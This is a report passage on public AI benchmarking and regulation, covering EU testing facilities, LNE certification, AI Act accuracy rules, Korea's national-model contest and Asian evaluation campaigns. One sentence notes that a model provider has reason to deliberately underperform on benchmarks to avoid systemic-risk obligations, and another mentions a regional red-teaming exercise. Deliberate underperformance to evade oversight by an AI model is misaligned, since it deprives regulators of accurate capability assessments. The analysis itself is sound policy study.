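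Discounts vary considerably. TEF-Health's *Consulting the Conception, Development and Evaluation Process of AI Systems* gives provisional prices of €5,000 to €10,000 for an LNE review of how a company develops and evaluates its AI, or €1,500 to €3,500 at the reduced rate, a discount of 65% to 70%. The Belgian research centre Multitel charges €1,000 to €1,300 a day for developing and testing AI models, or €700 to €1,000 at the reduced rate, a discount of 23% to 30%.

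### One product, from request to report

Median Technologies, a French company with about 230 employees at the end of 2022, was TEF-Health's first customer. It makes eyonis, a family of AI software for diagnosing cancer from medical images, and wanted to prepare for European certification. TEF-Health's *Success story* describes the service:

1. Median and LNE resumed an earlier contact after TEF-Health began. Median qualified for the discount, and the two agreed on the services it needed.
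2. LNE read Median's design documents, risk analysis and evaluation plan. It noted where information was missing and used the gaps to prepare questions.
3. LNE met the team developing the software. The meetings resembled a certification audit, and the questions came from LNE's own 2021 certification standard, adapted to the company.
4. LNE wrote a report on the strengths and weaknesses of Median's process.

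This service consisted of reading and discussion, so it produced no error rate. EBRAINS's *Service Provider’s Pitches #1* reports that LNE later ran a second service that measured the software's performance on validated data, but gives no scores.

One eyonis product, which checks CT scans for signs of lung cancer, received US clearance in February 2026 and the European CE mark in July. HLTH's *Median Technologies’ eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026) quotes the manufacturer's figures, which correspond to a miss rate of 6.7% and a false alarm rate of 7.6%. GMED certified the product for the CE mark. LNE, the laboratory that advised the company, has wholly owned GMED since August 2018 (LNE, 2018). None of these accounts links the advice to the certification decision.

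It is also unclear how much the advice helped. TEF-Health wrote that knowing the weak points "should help" Median towards certification, but when the Commission retold the case in its interim evaluation, it said the service had helped.

### Usage and the mid-term review

By the end of 2024 the four TEFs had supported 311 users, including 53 small or medium-sized companies. Public bodies and companies had invested €189.7 million, already more than the 2027 target of €180 million. The Commission concluded that the programme was on schedule, but it had no systematic data on what users gained, partly because grant recipients have no formal duty to track their users.

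*Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Commission's review, recommended both incentives to bring in more small companies and more attention to long-term finance. According to the study, investment in technical facilities is valuable in itself but cannot reach its full potential without supporting policies. The European Court of Auditors also reviewed EU support for AI, but its review covered 2018 to 2023, when the TEFs had barely opened (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*).

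A more recent running counter on TEF-Health's *Impact* page shows 158 contracts with 100 organisations. Of the organisations with a recorded size, 95% are small or medium-sized, compared with 17% in the Commission's count for all four TEFs, perhaps because the Commission defined users more broadly. Only 23 of the contracts crossed a national border, although the Commission chose networks partly to give companies access to sites across Europe.

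TEF-Health's €60 million budget divided by 158 contracts is about €380,000 per contract. The true cost per contract will be lower, because the budget also pays for equipment and future contracts, but €380,000 is far above the list price of LNE's review.

The counter also shows an average rise of 0.9 readiness levels per contract. This is weak evidence of a benefit because products under development usually mature anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar products developed without the service.

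### When the first funding ends

TEF-Health's project ends on 31 December 2027, as do the five-year projects of the other three TEFs. Free services are guaranteed only until then. Each consortium had to submit a business plan for continuing without the EU grant. The consortia may make a profit, which the Commission would like them to reinvest. Without new subsidies, a small company that now pays €1,500 to €3,500 for LNE's review would have to pay the full price.

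In the meantime, the EU is paying to add generative AI to the TEFs, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025). The report also describes a proposed European Competitiveness Fund for the next long-term budget, which would support digital technology from research to deployment. It is not yet clear whether the fund would pay for the TEFs. If it did, and kept the present rule that the EU covers half the cost, the partners would again have to raise the other half, which universities and public bodies have found difficult.

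### LNE and its certificate

LNE stands for Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais, the national laboratory for metrology and testing. Delaborde's *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA* explains that it is a public body under the ministry for industry and that its work includes measurement, calibration, testing and certification. Unlike LNE, NIST does not sell certificates.

LNE reports more than 900 evaluations of AI systems, including language software, image software and robots. It can test software by comparing the output with a database of labelled examples, much as NIST does. Robots need other methods because their actions change what they encounter next. Simulation lets LNE try many situations cheaply, including dangerous ones, and physical tests then reveal problems that the simulation left out, such as a wheel that slips. In 2021 LNE announced LEIA, a dedicated platform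 for this work with a budget of €785,000, about half of it from the state, according to ActuIA's *LNE presents its LEIA platform dedicated to the evaluation of artificial intelligence*.

The certification scheme dates from the same year. LNE drafted the standard with a group of large industrial companies from October 2020 and then held a public consultation. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* lists the four processes it covers:

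- design, which turns a customer's needs into specifications;
- development, including the training of the model and the quality of its data;
- evaluation, including the choice of metrics and test protocols;
- maintenance after the system enters use.

A certified company has follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months and must renew the certificate after three years. Clients include the construction group Colas and the bank Crédit Agricole. The consultancy Axionable was the first company to obtain the certificate, and its president says the certificate brought competitive advantages.

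The standard sets no requirements for what an AI system must be able to do. Two companies that specify, test and maintain their products properly could both hold the certificate, even if one's software made ten times as many errors as the other's. LNE nevertheless tells buyers that the certificate offers an objective basis for choosing among products. The certificate is reasonable evidence that a supplier works carefully, but a buyer who wants the more accurate product still needs test results. LNE also offers to certify AI functions as a separate service.

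### French speech and language campaigns

France ran public comparisons of language technology long before the TEFs. Technolangue, a government programme of the early 2000s, paid for eight evaluation campaigns on French under the name EVALDA. They covered tasks such as transcribing radio news, translating, answering questions, analysing sentences and understanding spoken requests. The main organiser was ELDA, a Paris agency that collects and distributes language data.

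LNE later served as a neutral scorer in Quaero, a programme of French and German companies and laboratories that ran from 2008 to 2013. Quaero developed ways of searching text, speech, pictures and video, and LNE evaluated many of the partners' systems. The shared tests were mainly for members of the programme.

LNE also evaluated systems in REPERE, a contest on identifying people in television programmes by voice, face and the names on screen. The main metric, which resembled word error rate, was the number of people a system missed, named wrongly or reported when they were absent, divided by the number actually present. If a scene showed two people, and a system named one wrongly and added a third who was absent, its error rate was 100%.

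### CLEF: searching in many languages

CLEF is the European counterpart of TREC. It grew out of a TREC track on searching documents in one language with a query in another, and became a separate campaign in 2000 as the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum. Europe suited it because the organisers needed native speakers of many languages to write topics and judge documents.

The organisers collected newspaper articles in several languages and prepared each topic in all of them. A team could, for instance, use the Italian topics to search the German articles. Assessors judged a pool of results for each language, as at TREC. Teams often reported their cross-language score as a percentage of their score for a search within one language. A system with an average precision of 0.36 from Italian topics and 0.45 from German ones would reach 80%. This percentage can mislead, because a poor German search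 engine can raise it by lowering the score for German topics.

Searching several languages at once was harder still. A system had to merge its German, French and Italian results into one list, but a score of 12 in one language might mean something different in another. Languages that attracted few teams also had less varied pools, so the assessors were more likely to miss relevant documents.

Since 2010, CLEF has stood for Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum. Researchers propose "labs", which correspond to TREC's tracks, and present the results at an annual conference. The 2025 conference in Madrid had 14 labs, on subjects such as fact-checking, identifying plants and animals, answering medical questions, and measuring how search engines' results change as their documents age. Many labs now have little to do with searching across languages.

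CLEF has already moved away from EU project funding, a change the TEFs also face. EU research projects supported it for years, and in 2013 its organisers founded a non-profit association to keep it going. Volunteers do much of the work, and participants use their own computers. A TEF would be much harder to run this way because it has to pay for salaried engineers, robots and hospital sites.

### Private tests and public comparisons

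A hospital choosing lung cancer software could learn little from a TEF. The published error rates for Median's software come from the manufacturer, and a rival might report lower ones because it used easier scans. A campaign could run both products on the same sealed scans and publish the results. The TEFs were set up to help manufacturers, who need to find faults before a product goes on sale and have good reason to keep them private. TEF-Health doesn't even publish how many customers it has in each country, in case someone identifies a company. It publishes selected cases, but these don't show how many products did badly.

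A campaign would not have identified the information missing from Median's documents, and it would not show whether the software works with a particular hospital's scanners or whether radiologists ignore its warnings. A TEF can examine these questions if the customer pays for the right service, but it cannot follow the product for years after the sale.

It is also unknown whether different sites would reach the same result. Metrology laboratories check this for physical quantities by each measuring the same object and comparing the results. The TEFs could do the same with an AI product and publish how much their results differed without naming the product's maker.

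## Benchmarks in European Union law

A company that tests its product at a European Testing and Experimentation Facility can keep the results private. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require makers of high-risk AI systems to tell their customers how accurate those systems are. But the Act does not prescribe a benchmark, so each maker chooses how to measure accuracy.

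A system can be high-risk under the Act because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, law enforcement and public services. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

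### What Article 15 requires

The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* contains three rules on accuracy:

- High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life.
- The European Commission must "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, together with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities.
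- Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.

The first and third rules bind providers, who can be fined for breaking them. The second only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It sets no deadline or budget, and it doesn't require anyone to build a benchmark or any provider to use an existing one. The Commission could arguably satisfy it by paying for a few studies. In early 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) found it uncertain whether any such benchmarks were being developed.

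Recital 74 of the Act, which explains the law's purpose but is not binding, connects this rule to legal metrology, the law on measuring instruments used in trade. It cites two directives on scales and other instruments as laws that ensure accurate measurement and fair transactions. Article 15 is much less specific than the directive on scales, which fixes the quantity, the test and the largest permitted error. For example, an ordinary shop scale that weighs in steps of 5 grams must show a 1 kg weight to within 2.5 grams when it is first checked.

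Authorities can therefore buy a scale and test whether it is legal. The European Commission (2026) reported that authorities in seven countries had bought 14 scales online and tested them against 11 criteria. Only one scale passed. Authorities could not yet run an equivalent test on AI systems, because nobody has decided what level of accuracy is appropriate for them.

### One provider's declaration

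Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the provider's choices with software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Such software would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. They begin with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate and point out that software that never reported melanoma could score about as high, because the disease is rare.

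Suppose a provider's software gives each mole a score and flags those above a threshold. The provider could test it on 100,000 people from the general population or on 1,000 patients referred to a skin clinic. In each group, 200 people have melanoma. The table shows invented results for three thresholds and for software that flags nothing. Accuracy is the share of all people classified correctly, and precision is the share of flagged people who have melanoma. For simplicity, the miss and false alarm rates are the same in both groups.

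| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy, general population | Precision, general population | Accuracy, clinic | Precision, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 100% | 0% | 99.8% | none flagged | 80.0% | none flagged |
| High threshold | 30% | 2% | 97.9% | 6.6% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| Middle threshold | 10% | 10% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 90.0% | 69.2% |
| Low threshold | 5% | 25% | 75.0% | 0.8% | 79.0% | 48.7% |

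The choice of metric matters most in the general population, where the software that finds no cancer has the highest accuracy. A provider could truthfully declare 97.9% accuracy for software that misses 60 of 200 melanomas, and Article 15 would not require it to declare the miss rate as well. In the Act, "accuracy" means how well a system does its intended job, not the percentage of cases it classifies correctly, but a provider may still use that percentage as a metric if it can justify the choice.

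The test population affects precision most. At the middle threshold, about seven in ten flagged patients at the clinic have melanoma, compared with fewer than one in fifty flagged people in the general population. A provider that tested the software at the clinic but sold it as a phone app would give its customers a very misleading precision figure. The Act requires test data to suit the system's intended purpose, so an authority would have grounds to object.

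To choose a threshold, the provider must decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. NIST makes the same decision when it sets the parameters of a detection cost function. If one missed melanoma counts as much as 100 false alarms, the high threshold gives the lowest weighted total of errors in the general population; if it counts as much as 1,000, the middle threshold does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people reject any exchange rate between a patient's death and a health service's time.

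The provider then has to decide whether the result is good enough to sell. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should perform better than the dermatologist, but software that supplements a visit to a general practitioner could perform less well. The first rule doesn't specify whether the software must outperform an average dermatologist or the best one, or whether it must do so on every metric.

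Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients, and the Act's documentation rules require providers to report it for the groups on whom they intend the system to be used. If only ten of the 200 people with melanoma have dark skin, a single extra miss changes the miss rate for dark skin by ten percentage points. Article 15 does not require a margin of error, so a figure based on ten people can appear as reliable as one based on 10,000. Another problem arises if some photographs of a patient are in the training data and others are in the test data, because the test then partly measures how well the software recognises that patient's skin.

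Two rival providers could therefore make different choices at every step and both comply. Each must record and justify its metrics in technical documentation, which authorities can inspect, but a hospital comparing the two products sees only the instructions for use.

### Harmonised standards

EU product laws usually state a general requirement and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these at the Commission's request. A standard takes legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume the provider meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. Providers may comply in other ways, but they then have to prove more themselves.

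The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards, including accuracy. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, will provide terms, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". A standard that covers both exam marking and melanoma detection can set out how providers should choose and justify a metric, but it can hardly specify an acceptable miss rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the standard to support correct procedure and leave the hard value judgements to providers.

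More specific standards may help somewhat. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, includes a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and an international one on evaluating language software. If providers calculated the miss rate the same way, their figures would be easier to compare, though each provider would still have its own test photographs.

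All this work is late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the usual final vote.

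By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had been published. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so it resembles the process certificate from the French laboratory LNE more than a test of accuracy. The accuracy standard was still in development. Accuracy and robustness had earlier been covered in a single draft, and DIN, the German standards body, opened its project on the separate accuracy part only on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

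Faster drafting gives outsiders less opportunity to object, and the committee's work was already hard to follow. In 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee and the minutes of one of its working groups. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, describes this request and calls for more openness. A different working group is drafting the accuracy standard, but openness matters there too, because a choice of metric can favour one company's products or one group of patients.

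### The new dates

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its reasons for the postponement include delays in the standards and in the appointment of national authorities. The provider of the melanoma software would have to declare the software's accuracy under Article 15 from August 2028.

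Some products will be exempt from the requirement for longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 15, for products covered by that law. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which will get equivalent rules under its own law.

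One amendment makes it easier to test a system's accuracy by ethnic group. Such a test requires knowing each person's ethnic group, and EU data protection law generally restricts the use of that information. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, so a hospital could check the melanoma software on its own patients.

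Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. She objects to the Act as too demanding of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint about accuracy, because providers will have longer to prepare but still do not know what level of accuracy is appropriate.

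### Benchmarks and general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and benchmarks help determine which of those rules apply. Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article provides for assessing capabilities with suitable tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but does not name a benchmark or set a score. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including evaluating the model by standardised methods.

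In practice a simpler measure does most of the work. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the limit, and one with 200 billion parameters would need 1.8 × 10²⁵. A provider can work this out before training starts, and nobody can raise or lower the figure by tuning prompts. But it measures what went into the model and not what the model can do, so a small, efficiently trained model could be very capable and still fall below the limit.

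Benchmarks can correct such errors. The Commission can designate a model below the limit after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's benchmark results, size, number of users and the range of tasks it can learn. A provider above the limit can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and poor benchmark results would be obvious evidence. Unlike providers in ordinary benchmarks, such a provider would have a reason to score badly, so the Commission could not simply trust the provider's own tests.

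Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a model itself, either to establish whether a provider complies when documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Article 92 does not specify which tests to run.

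The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. It can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before that date. The amending regulation calls for more permanent technical experts at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and gives the office more AI systems to supervise. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. No results of an Article 92 evaluation appear to be public.

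No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers providers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Testing support structures

The authorities that check products on the market will rarely have the staff and equipment to test AI systems. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" to help the authorities. This requirement applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*. The structures would test products for them, develop new methods and give independent advice. The Testing and Experimentation Facilities, by contrast, work for the companies that make the products.

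The EU has similar laboratories for other products. Dublin Chamber's *Newly Designated Union Testing Facility* (2024) reports that the Commission designated one for ecodesign and energy labels in May 2024. For AI, the Commission first offered €1.5 million for a pilot, in a call for proposals that also closed in May 2024. According to the call, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the pilot was to deliver a validated set of test procedures and tools, training material for authorities, preliminary tests of AI systems, and recommendations for a permanent facility. The Commission does not appear to have designated a permanent AI structure yet.

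### The Joint Research Centre's nine problems

The Commission has its own research service, the Joint Research Centre, which reviewed about 110 studies on the weaknesses of benchmarks. The review covers tests that software runs without human intervention. Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises its findings, which fall into nine groups:

- Data: developers of benchmarks collect, label or document their data badly.
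- Validity: many benchmarks do not measure what their developers claim, and some have no clear definition of it.
- Context: a test written in one culture may be a poor guide to performance in another.
- Scope: most tests cover a narrow range of tasks, often only text.
- Commercial origins: companies use benchmarks to impress customers, which discourages self-criticism.
- Gaming: developers can raise a score without improving the model, for example through contamination.
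- Habit: researchers keep using a benchmark because others use it, not because it is good.
- Speed: models improve until nearly all of them get top marks, and new tests arrive late.
- Unknown failures: a test cannot reveal a weakness that nobody thought to look for.

A public body could reduce some of these problems. It has no product to sell, it can pay for careful labelling, and it can keep its data sealed, as NIST does for face recognition. It would have more difficulty making its benchmarks valid. The Joint Research Centre warns that people do not agree on a stable ground truth for concepts such as fairness, so a benchmark for them can create false certainty. Official endorsement might make this worse. Delay would also be a problem, judging by the standards for high-risk systems, which are already more than a year late.

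The Joint Research Centre concludes that policymakers should help assess which benchmarks are trustworthy. It has since published six technical studies on general-purpose models, with methods and benchmarks that could influence how the Commission enforces the Act, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. The studies are not binding on providers, but they are the closest thing so far to an official view of how to test such models.

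### Should the EU set official benchmarks?

With an official benchmark, a provider could no longer choose the metric and test population that make its product look best, and a hospital could compare two products directly. A small company would know what to measure without hiring consultants to interpret "appropriate". Enforcement would also be cheaper. The authorities that bought the 14 scales online could tell that 13 were faulty only because they had a fixed test to apply.

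Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work, because high-risk systems are too varied and choosing them depends on values. Melanoma software, for example, may be good enough to help a general practitioner but not to replace a specialist. Providers would also have little reason to improve their systems after reaching a threshold. They might tune melanoma software to the photographs in the official test, at the expense of patients who look different from the people photographed.

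These objections are convincing against a single pass mark for all uses, but less so against a common test. NIST's face recognition test has no pass mark, and buyers decide what error rates they can accept. The EU could run a similar test for melanoma software and keep the word "appropriate" in the law. A common test would work best for narrow tasks with a reliable answer, such as a biopsy result, and less well for software that marks essays or ranks job applicants, where the correct answer is a matter of opinion.

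The main obstacle is probably money. A sealed melanoma test would need photographs and biopsy results from thousands of patients in several countries, with enough cases in each group to measure the miss rate for that group. Somebody would also have to replace the photographs as cameras changed. The Commission's pilot for testing AI on behalf of authorities had €1.5 million for all kinds of high-risk systems combined.

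## Public evaluations in Asia and the United Kingdom, and joint tests between countries

South Korea uses official scores to decide which companies keep public support, whereas the EU has no official benchmark with a pass mark. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. Teams that survive each evaluation round get to use government-funded chips. *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams* (Ahn, 2026) reports that six months' support is worth about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team.

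### South Korea's contest for a national model

Five consortia entered, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Digital Today sets out how the ministry divided the 100 points in the first round, whose results it announced in January 2026:

- Benchmarks carried 40 points. Tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, counted for 10, and 13 well-known international benchmarks for 20. The last 10 came from five benchmarks that compared each team's model with the foreign model it aimed to match.
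- Ten outside experts awarded 35 points after reading the teams' technical reports and training logs.
- Forty-nine specialist users, including founders of AI startups, awarded 25 points after trying websites that ran on the models.

LG came first with 90.2 points. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. NC AI had a low benchmark score. Naver Cloud was among the top four but failed a separate test of originality. Teams could use open-source components if they reset the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and trained the components afresh. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), Naver Cloud had not done this with the open-source components that processed video and sound. A benchmark measures how well a model performs, so it could not have shown who trained those components.

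The ministry then opened an extra place, and the startup Motif Technologies won it. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry drew criticism for changing its original rules to admit another team.

In the second round, in August 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII) replaced the international benchmarks. A private company in San Francisco calculates this index from nine tests that it runs itself. The ministry also added a panel of 185 members of the public, whom it selected at random from about 1,400 applicants. The table shows the points reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026).

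| Component (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAII (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Specialist users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best result on the international index but was eliminated with the lowest total score. It filed a formal objection asking for detailed scores and an explanation, though it said it did not want to overturn the outcome.

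### How the scoring rules decided the result

Motif complained, among other things, that its lead over LG on the index, 47.4 to 31.0, had shrunk to about four points. This happened because the ministry multiplied each index score by 0.25. If it had instead given the best model all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif's total would have been 78.9 and LG's 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated.

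Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defends the ministry's conversion in *Is Motif's Objection to the Evaluation Valid?* (2026). He argues that nobody knows what a gap of 16 index points means in practice, so giving it a large weight would be a statistical mistake. He adds that the index covers only English text. His first argument applies equally to the user ratings, since nobody knows what a gap of one point on a five-point scale means either. Motif lost more from those ratings than it gained from the index.

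At the August briefing, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said it was hard to call any component decisive, and that the public's ratings had not affected who was eliminated. Motif would indeed still have come last without those ratings. But if the ministry had left out both user panels, LG would have come last, with 50.1 points to Motif's 51.7.

The users knew which company had made each model, which may have affected their ratings. The specialists gave Motif an average of 2.8 out of 5, and the other teams between 3.6 and 3.9. If individual ratings varied by about one point, the chance error in each average would be only about 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Either a less usable product or a less familiar name would explain it. A larger panel could not separate these causes, but hiding the names would help.

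The ministry objected to blind testing on the grounds that users could work out a model's identity by asking it questions. But by November it was discussing a blind test for the third round with the remaining teams, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *"Blind" Test Hiding Developers under Review*. The ministry could test its concern by asking users to guess the developer after they have given their ratings.

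### Training for the test

A second dispute concerned "benchmaxing", the Korean press's term for tuning a model to a particular benchmark. Around July 2026, an American data company called AfterQuery offered contestants data and methods that could raise their scores on specific benchmarks, according to Seo (2026), in *Ministry Reviews Third Evaluation amid "Benchmaxing" Dispute*. AfterQuery later announced that it had been the only data partner for Motif's model. It advertised the model's results on several benchmarks, two of which were in the index at the time.

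In *Motif's Chief Denies "Benchmaxing"* (Seo, 2026), Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denies that the aim was a higher score. He says that a useful agent must handle many kinds of task, which takes data, and that scores rise because the agent improves. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. People in the industry replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs, so it cannot establish what data the model was trained on.

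Both sides may be right. Practising on tasks that resemble the test differs from contamination because the model never sees the test questions, and some of the practice may carry over to real work. The ministry could measure how much carries over by writing new tasks of the same kinds, keeping them secret, and comparing the scores. Motif's low marks from users do not show how much carries over, because the users were not testing the same abilities.

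Lee Seung-hyun argues that any outside index becomes a target once points depend on it. Artificial Analysis regularly changes its tests and weights to make them harder to target, but the ministry had announced a fixed scoring table in advance. He also criticises the expert panel because ten people controlled 35 points through judgments that nobody could reproduce. He recommends measuring usability by how often a model completes set tasks.

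### Who writes the rules and who sees the scores

The ministry adjusts its goals every six months and agrees the criteria with the contestants before each round. Early DARPA and TREC organisers also consulted participants, but a contestant with 40 billion won at stake has a strong reason to argue for criteria that suit its own model. The three surviving companies had all scored below Motif on the international index. Before the third round, their representatives called for different weights, and at least one wanted benchmarks to count for less.

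Publication of the results was also disputed. The ministry at first withheld the names of the leaders in each category to protect companies from commercial harm. Money Today (2026) reports that it released the names two days later, after complaints about transparency. The full scores followed on 27 August, after Motif had objected and the other teams had agreed. NIST can avoid naming winners in its speaker tests because no participant loses public funding, but Motif had been eliminated from the Korean programme and could not properly contest that decision until it had seen the figures.

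The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. The project originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models, but the government now accepts that those models have advanced faster than it expected. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won, due to begin in March, and quotes academics who doubt that anyone will need the contest's winners if that programme succeeds.

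### NTCIR and FIRE

Asia's older evaluations have much lower stakes. NTCIR, the Japanese counterpart of TREC, held its first workshop in 1999, and India's FIRE began in 2008. Both use pooled judgments and shared topics, but they had to handle features of language that hardly matter in English.

Japanese and Chinese writers put no spaces between words, so a search engine has to identify where each word begins. A simple alternative is to index every pair of neighbouring characters, but then a search for Kyoto (京都) would also find documents about Tokyo, because 東京都 ("Tokyo Metropolis") contains the same pair. NTCIR gave researchers a common collection on which to compare such methods.

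NTCIR also covered patents, which companies need to search and translate across languages. In its 2008 task on translating patents from Japanese to English, human judges preferred a system that followed hand-written grammatical rules, although statistical systems had higher BLEU scores. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so a translator must move words a long way, and BLEU can overlook mistakes in the order of longer phrases. The result showed that a metric that works well for French and English can be misleading for a more distant pair of languages.

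FIRE built collections of news articles in Indian languages, beginning with Bengali, Hindi and Marathi. Words in these languages take many endings, so a query may contain one form of a word and a relevant article another. Ljiljana Dolamic and Jacques Savoy, in Switzerland, used the 2008 collections to test software that strips the endings off. It raised average precision by about 18% for Bengali, 28% for Hindi and 42% for Marathi, compared with leaving words unchanged. Keeping only the first four letters of each word worked about as well, which offered an option for languages that lacked such software.

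### Singapore's tools and regional tests

Singapore's government has concentrated on tools that companies can use to test their own systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify in 2022. It combines technical tests, such as whether a system treats groups differently, with a checklist on how the company manages the system. It has no pass mark, and the company decides who sees the report, so a customer cannot use AI Verify to rank rival products. A companion toolkit called Moonshot runs benchmarks on language models.

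AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It covers local culture as well as language, because a model could do well on an American test translated into Thai without knowing much about Thailand.

Some harms are also specific to a culture, and people who live in it are more likely to notice them. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited people to test language models for such problems in several Asian languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls this the first red-teaming exercise of its kind for the Asia-Pacific region and reports that the results supplied data for new benchmarks. Participants in such an exercise look for failures, so the share of bad answers they find does not show how often ordinary users would get one.

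### Joint tests between countries

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national metrology institute, has run the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution since 2022. The hub offers a database of standards and training in how to use them. These resources can help a tester choose a method, but a buyer cannot use them to find out which of two products is more accurate.

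The international network of government AI institutes, which includes the UK's AI Security Institute, runs joint tests of AI models. These tests are the closest equivalent to the comparisons in which metrology laboratories all measure the same object. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and a larger group tested models in several languages in February 2025. The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents and did not include the United States. No later network-wide test appears to be public.

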